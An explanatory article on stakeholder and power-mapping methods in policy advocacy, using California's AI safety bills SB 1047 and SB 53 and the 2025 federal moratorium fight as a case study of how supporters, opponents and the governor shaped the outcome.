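# Stakeholder and power mapping in AI policy advocacy

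## What a power map is and how to make one

A power map is a chart that sorts the stakeholders in one decision by position and power, often with lines to show who influences whom. A stakeholder is a person or organisation that can affect the decision or is affected by it. Advocates draw a power map before a campaign to find out who can grant what they want and who can reach that person. Community organisers teach this practice as power mapping, while managers, aid agencies and health-policy researchers teach a similar method, stakeholder analysis, in which they list the stakeholders in a decision and record each one's interest, position and power. Anyone who backs a bill to regulate artificial intelligence faces the same task, as the supporters of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, did in 2023 and 2024.

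Interest is what a stakeholder stands to gain or lose from the decision. Position is the stakeholder's view of the proposal, from strong support to strong opposition. A stakeholder's position may not match its interest. For example, a software firm that would lose money under a bill might stay neutral because a public fight would hurt it more. Power is how much a stakeholder can change the outcome, through formal authority or through influence on those who hold it.

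The decision-maker, whom organisers also call the "target", is a named person with formal authority to grant or refuse what the advocate wants. A veto player is someone who can stop the proposal alone, such as a committee chair or a governor. A coalition is a group of organisations that work together for or against a proposal, even if their reasons differ.

### Where the method comes from

Civil rights organisers mapped power before the practice had a name. In *The Power of Mapping*, an essay for the African American Intellectual History Society, the historian Charles McKinney writes that the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference often sent teams ahead of a major campaign. The teams learned who held influence in the local Black community, who would welcome protests, who would oppose them and how much persuading everyone else would need.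 They also gathered information on the likely white resistance, and the organisations fitted their plans to what the teams found. McKinney credits this scouting with shaping the outcome of all the well-known campaigns, but his essay is too short to establish such a broad claim.

The Midwest Academy (2015), which trains activists in the United States, fits the questions on a one-page strategy chart with five columns: goals, organisational considerations, constituency, decision-maker and tactics. In its example, the long-term goal is affordable housing for all, the intermediate goal is a state housing trust fund, and the short-term goal is a yes vote from Representative Smith. Nobody seems to know who drew the first power map, but Beautiful Trouble's *Power Mapping to Design a Winning Campaign Strategy*, a guide from an online toolbox for activists, dates the method's wide use to the 1980s.

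Management writers also developed a grid, but they started from a different problem. Mendelow (1981), in *Environmental Scanning*, wanted to help companies decide which outsiders to watch and how often. One axis was power, which Mendelow traced to the resources a stakeholder could withhold, the lack of alternatives to it, its authority and its influence, and proposed scoring each from 1 to 5. The other axis was dynamism, meaning how fast the basis of that power was changing. Mendelow recommended continuous monitoring for powerful stakeholders in fast-changing settings and none for weak stakeholders in stable ones.

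Teaching materials now credit Mendelow with a different grid, which sets power against interest. The University of Birmingham attributes that version to "Mendelow, 1991". *Rolling Back from the Power/Interest Matrix* (Horton and Pilkington, 2014) gives the same year, citing a strategy textbook, but names the second International Conference on Information Systems as the place of publication. That conference met in 1981 and published the dynamism paper, so the later date is probably a mistake. Interest replaced dynamism at some point between the 1981 conference and the current teaching materials.

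In health policy, Michael Reich of Harvard published a guide to political mapping in 1994 and later turned the method into a computer program, PolicyMaker. Varvasovszky and Brugha (2000) cite Reich's guide in a how-to paper whose running example is Varvasovszky's study of alcohol policy in Hungary. Development agencies have their own versions, such as Net-Map, a cheap way to draw influence networks from interviews without software. *Understanding stakeholders and political networks* (Piron and Mwamba, 2026), a guidance note written with UK government funding, combines the stakeholder list and the network map in one seven-step procedure.

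Schools of public policy teach power mapping as a professional skill. In *Advocacy Lab* (Getsos, 2024), a course at New York University's Wagner school, teams of students pick a state and an issue, make a power map and use it to plan a legislative campaign. Each student must interview stakeholders at least twice, for half an hour each time. *Advocacy & Policy Change* (Rigby, 2024), a George Washington University course, includes power mapping in its learning objectives, along with drafting legislative text and writing public comments. But Rigby teaches power mapping as part of community-based advocacy, and covers how to target elected officials in a different week.

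### Two grids that look alike

Organisers draw a power map with agreement on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical one. A committee chair who dislikes the bill goes at the top on the "disagree" side, and a student group that loves it goes at the bottom on the "agree" side. The campaign then looks for people near the top whom it could move towards agreement. Eric Dirnbach, a union activist whose 2022 guide the Climate Advocacy Lab hosts, tells organisers to rate their allies' power realistically. He keeps committed opponents on the map so that the campaign can prepare for what they will do, but advises against spending much time on them because they usually cannot grant the demand.

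The management grid plots power against interest, while the organisers' map plots power against agreement. In the version of the grid that the University of Birmingham reproduces, the user engages closely with stakeholders who are high on both axes, keeps the powerful but uninterested ones satisfied, keeps the interested but weak ones informed, and spends minimum effort on the rest. This suits a manager who is introducing a change and must decide how to divide their attention. It is less useful to an advocate because it puts a senator who wrote a bill in the same box as a powerful, interested trade association that is trying to defeat it.

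Some authors deal with this by redefining "interest". Piron and Mwamba measure interest in solving the issue, so a powerful minister who opposes a reform counts as a low-interest "blocker", even though he has more at stake than almost anyone. The University of Birmingham's *How to conduct stakeholder mapping* likewise has researchers give a low interest score to an MP whose party openly opposes their idea. But a "blocker" on such a grid may be either hostile or indifferent, and an advocate would treat the two quite differently.

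Separate columns are safer than a single axis. Varvasovszky and Brugha record each stakeholder's interest in the issue, its influence, its position and the issue's impact on it separately. They list Hungary's Association of Spirit Producers as having low interest and high influence, opposed, and highly affected by the issue, a combination that a single axis could not show.

Neither grid shows how much effort a group will put in. Dirnbach, in the Climate Advocacy Lab guide, calls effort a third dimension, since an influential group may agree strongly with a campaign and still do no more than sign a petition.

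### Why the names on a map are people

The decision-maker on the Midwest Academy chart is "always a person with a name, not an institution". Beautiful Trouble explains that people inside institutions make the decisions. In its example, a Canadian mining company is polluting a village's land in Mali. "The company" could mean the regional director in Mali or the chief executive in Canada, and the villagers may have no influence over either. "The government" could mean anyone from the mayor to the president. Each of these people has different concerns and listens to different people, and a campaign can only address the concerns and go through the people it knows about.

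Naming individuals rather than whole institutions matters most close to the decision and less further away. Piron and Mwamba separate a minister from the civil servants in the same ministry because their interests and influence differ. For Varvasovszky and Brugha, the level of detail depends on the purpose of the analysis. In a study of road-injury policy across several ministries, the health ministry can be one entry. In a study of decentralising health services, its divisions need separate entries because they want different things. A single resignation can make a map of named people out of date.

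### The seven steps

Piron and Mwamba illustrate their procedure with an invented country, where an international organisation wants the state to stop controlling farm prices and marketing. They begin by fixing one objective and the decision that depends on the analysis. The organisation's country director must decide whether liberalisation is realistic and, if so, how to support it. An aim such as "better farm policy" would be too vague to show whose agreement the organisation needs.

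The next step is to gather evidence. Newspapers, minutes and economic studies show the formal process; interviews are more likely to show how decisions really get made. Piron and Mwamba recommend using several kinds of source and checking them against each other. In Hungary, a letter from a respected international research institute helped Varvasovszky get interviews, but Varvasovszky and Brugha warn that an introduction from a powerful stakeholder can influence what interviewees say.

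The third step is to list the stakeholders. Piron and Mwamba start with a long list, going through government, business, civil society and foreign organisations in turn and adding people who hold no office, such as party donors. Workshop participants write down names alone before they compare them, so that the loudest person does not decide who is on the list. The team then cuts it to the 20–30 most relevant stakeholders. Varvasovszky ended each interview in Hungary by asking who else mattered, and reached almost 30 stakeholders that way. Bryson (2004), in *What to do when stakeholders matter*, points out that the definition of a stakeholder determines who counts, and recommends starting with a broad one. For the same reason, Piron and Mwamba ask who is missing before they finalise the list.

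In the fourth step, the team writes down what it knows about each name: formal and informal sources of power, interest in the reform, and influence over it. The entries are sentences, and much of the useful information is in their qualifications. The invented country's finance minister strongly supports reform and has high influence, but cannot prevail without the president. The president is the "final veto player", and his advisers have no authority over farm policy but help decide which options he sees.

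In the fifth step, the team places the stakeholders on the grid and then draws a network map, a diagram of the ties between stakeholders that helps to find routes to a decision-maker. An arrow shows who influences whom, and its thickness shows how strongly. Piron and Mwamba also record how good the evidence for each tie is, whether the tie is growing or fading, and how easily it could break. The last two apply Mendelow's question about changing power to relationships.

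For larger maps, software can add simple measures. The farming example has 14 actors and 33 ties out of a possible 14 × 13 / 2 = 91, so the network's density is 33/91, or about 0.36. The average actor has 2 × 33 / 14, or about 4.7, ties. The advisers rank third for centrality despite having no formal role, which a grid alone would not have shown. Even so, Piron and Mwamba think a hand-drawn map of 6–10 well-understood actors will usually teach a team more than a software map of 50 with little evidence for each tie.

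Organisers draw the network more simply. Beautiful Trouble puts the decision-maker in the middle of a sheet of paper and arranges everyone else, including the campaigners, around that person with arrows. If the campaigners have no route to the decision-maker, they pick a secondary target, someone they can influence who can influence the decision-maker, and draw a new map around that person. The Midwest Academy notes that most campaigns do not use a secondary target.

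The sixth step is to use the map to choose a strategy. In the example, foreign organisations have almost no access to the agriculture minister, who opposes the reform. Large producers have access to him, and although they need his licences, they would profit from exports. One option is to give the producers evidence that export growth would improve the minister's standing with the president. Another is to reach the president through his advisers. Sometimes the map shows that the aim is out of reach, in which case Piron and Mwamba advise starting again with a more modest one.

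The last step is to write an engagement plan, a table of who will approach whom, through which channel and with what message. For the agriculture minister, the organisation plans to keep meeting his chief of staff, a former colleague, and to arrange talks with ministers from similar countries that have carried out such reforms.

### A worked example: a bill and its veto players

Suppose a hypothetical bill in an American state has a 0.9 chance of passing committee, a 0.9 chance of passing on the floor if it gets there, and a 0.4 chance of getting past the governor if it passes. If the legislature would not override a veto, the bill's chance of becoming law is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324.

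If the advocates make the committee certain, the overall chance rises to 1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, a gain of 0.036. If they instead raise the governor's figure to 0.6, it rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, a gain of 0.162. Part of the difference comes from the larger increase, 0.2 against 0.1, but an increase of 0.1 with the governor would still add 0.081, more than twice the gain in committee. In general, if the overall chance is P and the chance at one stage is p, raising that stage by d adds d × P/p, so the same increase adds the most at the weakest stage. The weakest stage also limits the overall chance, which for this bill would be 0.4 even if the committee and the floor were both certain.

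The sum leaves out how much work each gain takes. If a gain of 0.1 with the governor takes three times as much work as a gain of 0.1 in committee, the committee is the better target. The stages also affect one another, since an amendment that wins over the governor may lose votes on the floor.

Scoring systems can lead a team away from this reasoning. The University of Birmingham guide has users rate power and interest out of ten, though it acknowledges that there is no objective rating of power. The guide only plots these ratings, but a team may be tempted to go further, multiplying each stakeholder's position by its power and adding up the results. The table does this for the invented bill, scoring position from −3 to +3 and power from 1 to 10.

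| Stakeholder | Position | Power | Score if the governor leans against | Score if the governor will veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | +2 | 8 | +16 | +16 |
| Floor leader | +2 | 8 | +16 | +16 |
| Union federation | +3 | 6 | +18 | +18 |
| Research institute | +3 | 3 | +9 | +9 |
| Trade association | −3 | 7 | −21 | −21 |
| Governor | −1 or −3 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| Total | | | +28 | +8 |

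In the last column, the total is still positive even though the bill has no chance of passing. Three more research institutes would raise it to 35, higher than when the bill could still pass. Adding the scores lets support in one place offset refusal in another, which is not possible in a chain of approvals. It is better to list the veto players first, in the order they act, and then work out which of them each of the other stakeholders can influence. The trade association matters because the governor may take its calls, not because of the 21 points.

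In California, a bill's sponsor has the most reason to make such a list. A sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes a bill, helps to draft it and campaigns for it. Several organisations that do this together are called co-sponsors. The list may also have to include Congress, because a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject (pre-emption).

### Limits of the method

Much of what goes on a map is guesswork. Varvasovszky and Brugha observe that a stakeholder may voice support for a policy while quietly obstructing it, and that an official's answers may contradict their organisation's views. They favour a team over a lone analyst because colleagues can question each other's assumptions. Piron and Mwamba's column for strength of evidence also helps, because a neat diagram looks more certain than the judgements behind it. In their example, the evidence is weak for smallholders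 and women farmers, who are also among the least powerful people on the map.

Maps also go out of date as stakeholders gain or lose influence. Varvasovszky expected Hungary's spirit producers to lose influence partly because their most prominent leader, a member of parliament, had fallen seriously ill. Brugha and Varvasovszky's *Stakeholder Analysis* (2000), a companion review, treats the method as useful for prediction only for a limited time. Piron and Mwamba recommend brief notes after important meetings, a half-hour review every quarter and a quick revision after an election or a cabinet reshuffle, with one person responsible for the file.

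A harder objection is that mapping from a bill means starting with a question already on the agenda. The map's makers will see who is fighting the bill, but not the bills that someone talked a legislator out of introducing. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that winning an open contest is only the most visible use of power. People can also keep a question from coming to a decision, or shape what others want so that nobody raises it. John Gaventa used these ideas to study why people with clear grievances in an Appalachian mining valley had stayed quiet for so long. Piron and Mwamba do include "invisible power", meaning dominant ideologies, values and social norms, among the kinds of power to consider, but it is hard to see where on the grid a social norm would go.

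Their general answer to the critics is that a map is a hypothesis to test and update. This is a fair reply to the criticisms about guesswork and staleness, provided that the team writes down specific predictions in advance. "The chair will schedule a hearing by March" is easier to test than "the chair is a supporter," and the team can revise the map if the prediction turns out to be false. The reply is weaker on agenda-setting, because later events can't contradict an entry that nobody thought to make.

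There is also little evidence that mapping wins campaigns. Varvasovszky and Brugha suggest repeating an analysis later to see how far influential stakeholders have moved, but that would not show what moved them. Dirnbach admits in the Climate Advocacy Lab guide that he has probably never used the full set of planning tools in one of his own campaigns. He cites no study of how often groups that plan this way win, and asks readers who know of one to contact him.

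## SB 1047: the people who decided it and what advocates did, 2023–2024

California's SB 1047 is a useful test of what a power map can add. The bill passed every vote in the legislature, but one person, Governor Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version, also lists outside audits, a 72-hour deadline to report safety incidents, whistleblower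 protections, identity checks on large customers of computing clusters, and a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The state attorney general would have enforced the rules.

### From intent bill to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an intent bill in September 2023. An intent bill only announces a plan for legislation, and Wiener used it to look for supporters. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The votes below come from the action log on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

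| Date (2024) | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
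| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

SB 1047 received two noes in total across its first six votes and 28 across its last three. Seven of the 16 Assembly members who voted no were Democrats, and two Republicans voted yes.

The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), confirms that the Assembly vote was 48–16, but other accounts give different totals. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives 41–9, and KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* gives both 41–9 and 41–16. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, gives 49–15. Reporters probably noted the lower figures before everyone had voted, since 41 is the smallest majority in an 80-seat house.

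Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had only 48 supporters.

### The map in September 2024

This table reconstructs the map as it stood just before the veto, so it includes things nobody could have known when the campaign began.

| Actor | Interest | Position | Power | Route to Newsom |
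|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | The bill's author | Strong support | Could amend the bill and steer it through both houses | Direct, as author |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Preventing AI catastrophes | Strong support (co-sponsor) | Technical expertise | Letters from scientists |
| Economic Security California Action | Sharing AI's benefits widely; CalCompute | Strong support (co-sponsor) | Standing among progressive groups | Public campaigning |
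| Encode Justice | A voice for young people on AI | Strong support (co-sponsor) | Volunteers and publicity | Actors' open letter |
| Anthropic | Would have had to comply; wanted flexible rules on catastrophic risk | Leaned in favour | Credibility as a developer | Letter from its chief executive |
| OpenAI | Would have had to comply; wanted federal rules | Opposed | Best-known AI developer | Lobbyist |
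| Google | Would have had to comply | Opposed | Large lobbying budget | Lobbyists; founders' friendship with Newsom |
| Meta | Would have had to comply; released its models openly | Opposed | Large lobbying budget | Lobbyists |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in AI start-ups | Strong opposition | Money and publicity | Lobbyist close to Newsom |
| Fei-Fei Li | Open research; her own start-up | Opposed | Scientific reputation | Op-ed, through Pelosi |
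| Eight House Democrats | Congress's role in AI; local technology firms | Opposed | Standing in Newsom's party | Letter asking for a veto |
| Nancy Pelosi | Represented San Francisco | Opposed | Seniority in the party | Public statement |
| Ron Conway | Stakes in AI companies | Opposed | Political donations | Personal ally |
| Elon Musk | Owned an AI company; had long favoured regulation | Mild support | Fame | Public post |
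| SAG-AFTRA (actors' union) | Protecting performers from AI copies | Support | Political influence and famous members | Letters |

Counting supporters and opponents would have poorly predicted the Assembly vote. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it, according to a Senate tally reported by Pluribus News. The Assembly then passed it by three to one.

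The last column also changes how Elon Musk's endorsement looks. Astral Codex Ten's author was most excited about this one, because opponents had painted the bill as the work of Democrats who wanted to crush progress. But Musk's wording was lukewarm. In a news story that iSideWith reposted, he writes that California "should probably pass" the bill. His relations with Newsom had also soured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. After Musk shared a doctored video of Kamala Harris, Newsom pledged to outlaw such voice manipulation in advertisements. Musk may have helped with the public, but he was a poor messenger to the governor.

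### Documented ties and alleged motives

Newsom has personal and political ties to the technology industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding and that Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. Conway, an early-stage investor, was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on lobbying in Sacramento over SB 1047 and dozens of other measures. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there that spring.

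Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the public campaign against the bill, hired the Newsom confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. It also says that Conway has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and reportedly lobbied hard against the bill.

The claim that Newsom was repaying his donors is an inference from these ties. Astral Codex Ten puts Conway near the top of the list of people the governor owed favours, but its author admits not fully understanding why Conway cared about this bill. The same post first attributes Pelosi's opposition to her representing San Francisco and having many friends and donors who invested in technology. It then speculates that she was protecting her own investments, or trying to weaken Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress,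 and calls both ideas conspiratorial.

Newsom sometimes acted against the tech industry's wishes. In 2024 he signed a bill limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. In 2022 he signed a children's privacy bill that another trade group, NetChoice, then challenged in court. His ties to the industry made a veto more likely but did not determine how he would treat any particular bill.

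### How one argument travelled

Li, a Stanford professor whom admirers call the "godmother of AI", had publicly opposed the bill by mid-July, as had the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun (Fortune, 2024). In early August she published an op-ed saying that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, in which companies release models for others to download and modify. On 7 August Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener a letter criticizing the bill. By 9 August the state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), was circulating the op-ed and the letter.

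On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom, asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. The next day, Pelosi issued a statement, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that cited their letter and referred readers to Li. Business groups then used the politicians as authorities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna when it asked for a veto on 22 August, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, which industry groups backed, cited the House letter. Anyone in the governor's office who counted each document as a separate opinion would have counted some people's opinions several times.

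The trail of citations and Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Li's start-up are documented, but the claim that the firm supplied her argument is not. Li could have objected as an academic who depends on open models. The House members also did not rely on her alone. In a follow-up letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) cited testimony to their own committee, academic papers and a joint statement on openness. They said their staff were in regular contact with academics, civil society and open-source developers as well as venture capitalists.

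The kill-switch claim was also wrong. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so downloaded copies would be unaffected. The committee's analysis did little to stop the claim, which was simple and came from a famous scientist.

However, Newsom (2024) did not give that claim as a reason for his veto, and his veto message mentioned neither kill switches nor open source. He did ask for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", which is close to Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint that the bill had no sound evidentiary basis. But he rejected their view that the state should defer to Congress, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". If the letters influenced him, it was probably not through the argument that had spread most widely.

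### What the supporters did

Much of the campaign resembled stakeholder mapping, but supporters found the bill's author partly by luck. Wiener was already interested in AI because he had been going to gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and activists discussed it. The three co-sponsors complemented one another. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund knew the technology, Encode Justice was a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action was a progressive group with no particular focus on catastrophe. CalCompute was Economic Security California Action's idea. According to Astral Codex Ten, "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the groups' wish lists.

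The most careful work was with Anthropic. In July the company offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, it wanted him, among other changes, to drop a proposed state regulator called the Frontier Model Division, the identity checks on computing customers, and the references to perjury. It also wanted penalties only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Wiener's August amendments removed the regulator and narrowed the penalties, but kept the identity checks. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this." The company never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though supporters have described the letter as an endorsement.

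The concessions bought less elsewhere. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged "great improvements" and still wanted the legislature to reject the bill.

Supporters also used polls. After opponents released one with loaded wording, supporters agreed on a neutral description of the bill with people from the other side, and Californians backed it by 62% to 25%. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) addressed their statement of support, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, to Newsom and the leaders of both houses, who could do most to stop the bill. Near the end, Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA as signatories. The policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, complained that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Members of a coalition normally have different motives, but this left the signatories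 less able to answer questions about the bill.

The SB 1047 supporters who gave Astral Codex Ten their account focused on endorsements, polls and donors rather than on any stakeholder map made beforehand. This is weak evidence about whether they made one, because a campaign has little reason to publish a document that lists its allies' weaknesses.

### Would a map have saved the bill?

Several important entries in a power map of SB 1047 were available in February 2024. The state constitution gave Governor Newsom a veto, and his friendships, his donors and his book praising government technology were public. In 2023 he had vetoed a Teamsters union bill requiring human operators in heavy autonomous vehicles. It was also predictable that large AI developers would lobby against new duties.

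Other entries did not exist yet or would have been hard to find. OpenAI had no lobbyist in Sacramento, and Li's company was new. Conway was a visible donor, but so were Eric Schmidt of Google, Reed Hastings of Netflix and the founders of DoorDash, who had also each given more than $100,000 against the recall. A map drawn in February could have listed all of these donors without showing which one would make this bill a priority. Conway's connection looks much more important than the others' now that the outcome is known.

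The intervention from Congress surprised the bill's supporters. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it a rare move, and Sunny Gandhi called it "frankly surprising" in *Setting the Record Straight*, Encode Justice's reply. Supporters told Astral Codex Ten that Pelosi's involvement had surprised them too. In her letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. If an advocate had asked her in February, she might truthfully have said that she would stay out of it.

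Still, a map could have listed her as a powerful stakeholder with an unknown position. She represented San Jose and her committee dealt with AI, so an early briefing would have taken little effort. It might have removed her mistaken objections, though probably not her belief that Congress should write the rules.

Stakeholder mapping could more plausibly have improved the text of the bill. Anthropic blamed much of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who it said had underrated the need to avoid collateral damage "until very late in the process". *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) makes a similar point about the first draft, which contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that alarmed open-source developers. Interviews with developers before February could have exposed both problems. Wiener would then have made some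 of his concessions before opponents organised around the original text.

Even so, it is unclear that a cleaner draft would have won over Newsom. Days before the veto, he said of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times. He also described standing backstage at a conference while two AI experts argued over whether he should sign. He may have made the remark about the call to avoid giving an answer. If he meant it seriously, he was still undecided in September, and supporters needed someone he trusted who could reach him in the final days. A stakeholder map might have helped them choose that person, but they could not have used it to predict who would call him next.

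In explaining his veto, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, so it would cover basic uses of a large system and miss dangerous uses of a small one. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone really holds this view, since most opponents had feared that the bill would reach small developers, and supporters had offered the size limits to reassure them. But other critics did share part of the objection. They had argued since at least July that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, and they included researchers who did not need Newsom's favour.

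That disagreement would have been hard to resolve through negotiation. Dropping the size threshold would have brought start-ups and universities under the bill, and regulating uses instead would have abandoned its main purpose of making developers check for catastrophic dangers before release. But the threshold alone is unlikely to explain the veto, because SB 53, the successor Newsom signed in 2025, also selects models by the computing power used to train them.

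## After the veto: SB 53, federal pre-emption and the choice of allies, 2025–2026

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems). Wiener had changed both his approach to the governor and the contents of the bill, so it is hard to tell which change led Newsom to sign.

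### How Wiener got the signature

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Wiener describes two of the group's members as opponents of SB 1047 and one as more sympathetic (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

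Wiener began with a short version of SB 53 that contained the two least controversial parts of the old bill, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. He said he would consider adding more once the group had reported. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, favoured a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any particular bill. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that would require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

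SB 53's co-sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. They presented the bill as the governor's own idea. In a press release from Encode AI (2025), Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action credits the new provisions to "Gov. Newsom's AI commission". After the bill passed, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described it as the work of experts Newsom had convened and pointed out that it created no new liability for harms caused by AI.

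Anthropic, which had leaned towards supporting SB 1047 without endorsing it, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the earlier bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and soon outdated. He also thought SB 53 could have gone further.

### Better politics or a weaker bill?

SB 53 requires much less of developers. The comparison below draws mainly on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's final text.

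| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
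| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

The maximum penalty for a first offence under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train and $100 million for one that cost $1 billion. Under SB 53 it is $1 million for both. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, but Wiener lowered it in the last weeks of the session. The same amendments removed audits that would have started in 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and let developers keep their assessments of internally used models out of public view. OpenAI and others apparently had input, according to a Politico headline that KQED linked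 to.

Wiener's own explanation is mostly about the bills' contents. SB 1047 was a liability law, he told Frazier and colleagues, and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 became a transparency law. The pattern of opposition supports him. Opponents of SB 1047 far outnumbered its supporters, while the committee's list for SB 53 has more than 50 supporters, five opponents and four groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. CalChamber was one of those four, and in a joint letter, it and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for the recent changes.

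The expert group also mattered, perhaps more because of who had appointed it than because of its advice. SB 53 departs from the group's report in at least two ways. The group had emphasised independent evaluation, but the legislature dropped the audits. The group had also warned against rules based on the size of the developer, because small companies can build dangerous models, but SB 53 applies its main duties only above a revenue threshold. CalChamber and its allies quoted that warning back to Wiener. Newsom had made almost the same complaint about SB 1047, but he signed SB 53.

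It is therefore unlikely that Newsom signed SB 53 because it met his stated objections. More plausibly, its lighter duties gave most companies little reason to oppose it, and the expert group let Newsom sign without appearing to reverse himself. These two explanations are hard to separate, because letting the governor's experts set the agenda also meant giving up on liability. A bill as strong as SB 1047 would probably have failed again, even with the same careful handling.

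Wiener's account also gives some reason to doubt that earlier consultation would have saved SB 1047. He says he texted the 2023 intent bill to venture capitalists and senior technology figures, including people he expected to dislike it, and later sent some of them a draft. Few replied, and some who called the draft reasonable later opposed it. By 2025 the people on such a list knew that a Wiener bill could reach the governor's desk, so they had a reason to reply.

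In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that the next safety bill would have a harder time, because its opponents were now organised and Newsom had discredited computing thresholds. He was wrong about Sacramento, where SB 53 kept the threshold and met less resistance. His prediction has held up better in Washington, where the industry put its main effort into stopping states from passing such laws.

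### The moratorium

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. It would have blocked SB 53 and offered no federal safety rules in exchange. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The opposition included child-safety groups, unions, musicians, state officials of both parties and AI safety organisations. Encode says it led five open letters in six weeks, representing over 150 organisations and more than 850 parents, and calls its role "instrumental". The letters show how broad the opposition was, but not which groups changed senators' minds.

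The decisive senator was probably Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. Blackburn briefly agreed to a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, then withdrew and moved to strike it. By the time of the vote the moratorium was lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the 99 votes are a poor measure of how close the fight had been. On a power map, musicians and parents would have been much closer to Blackburn than researchers worried about catastrophic risk, which is the best evidence in the whole story for a broad alliance.

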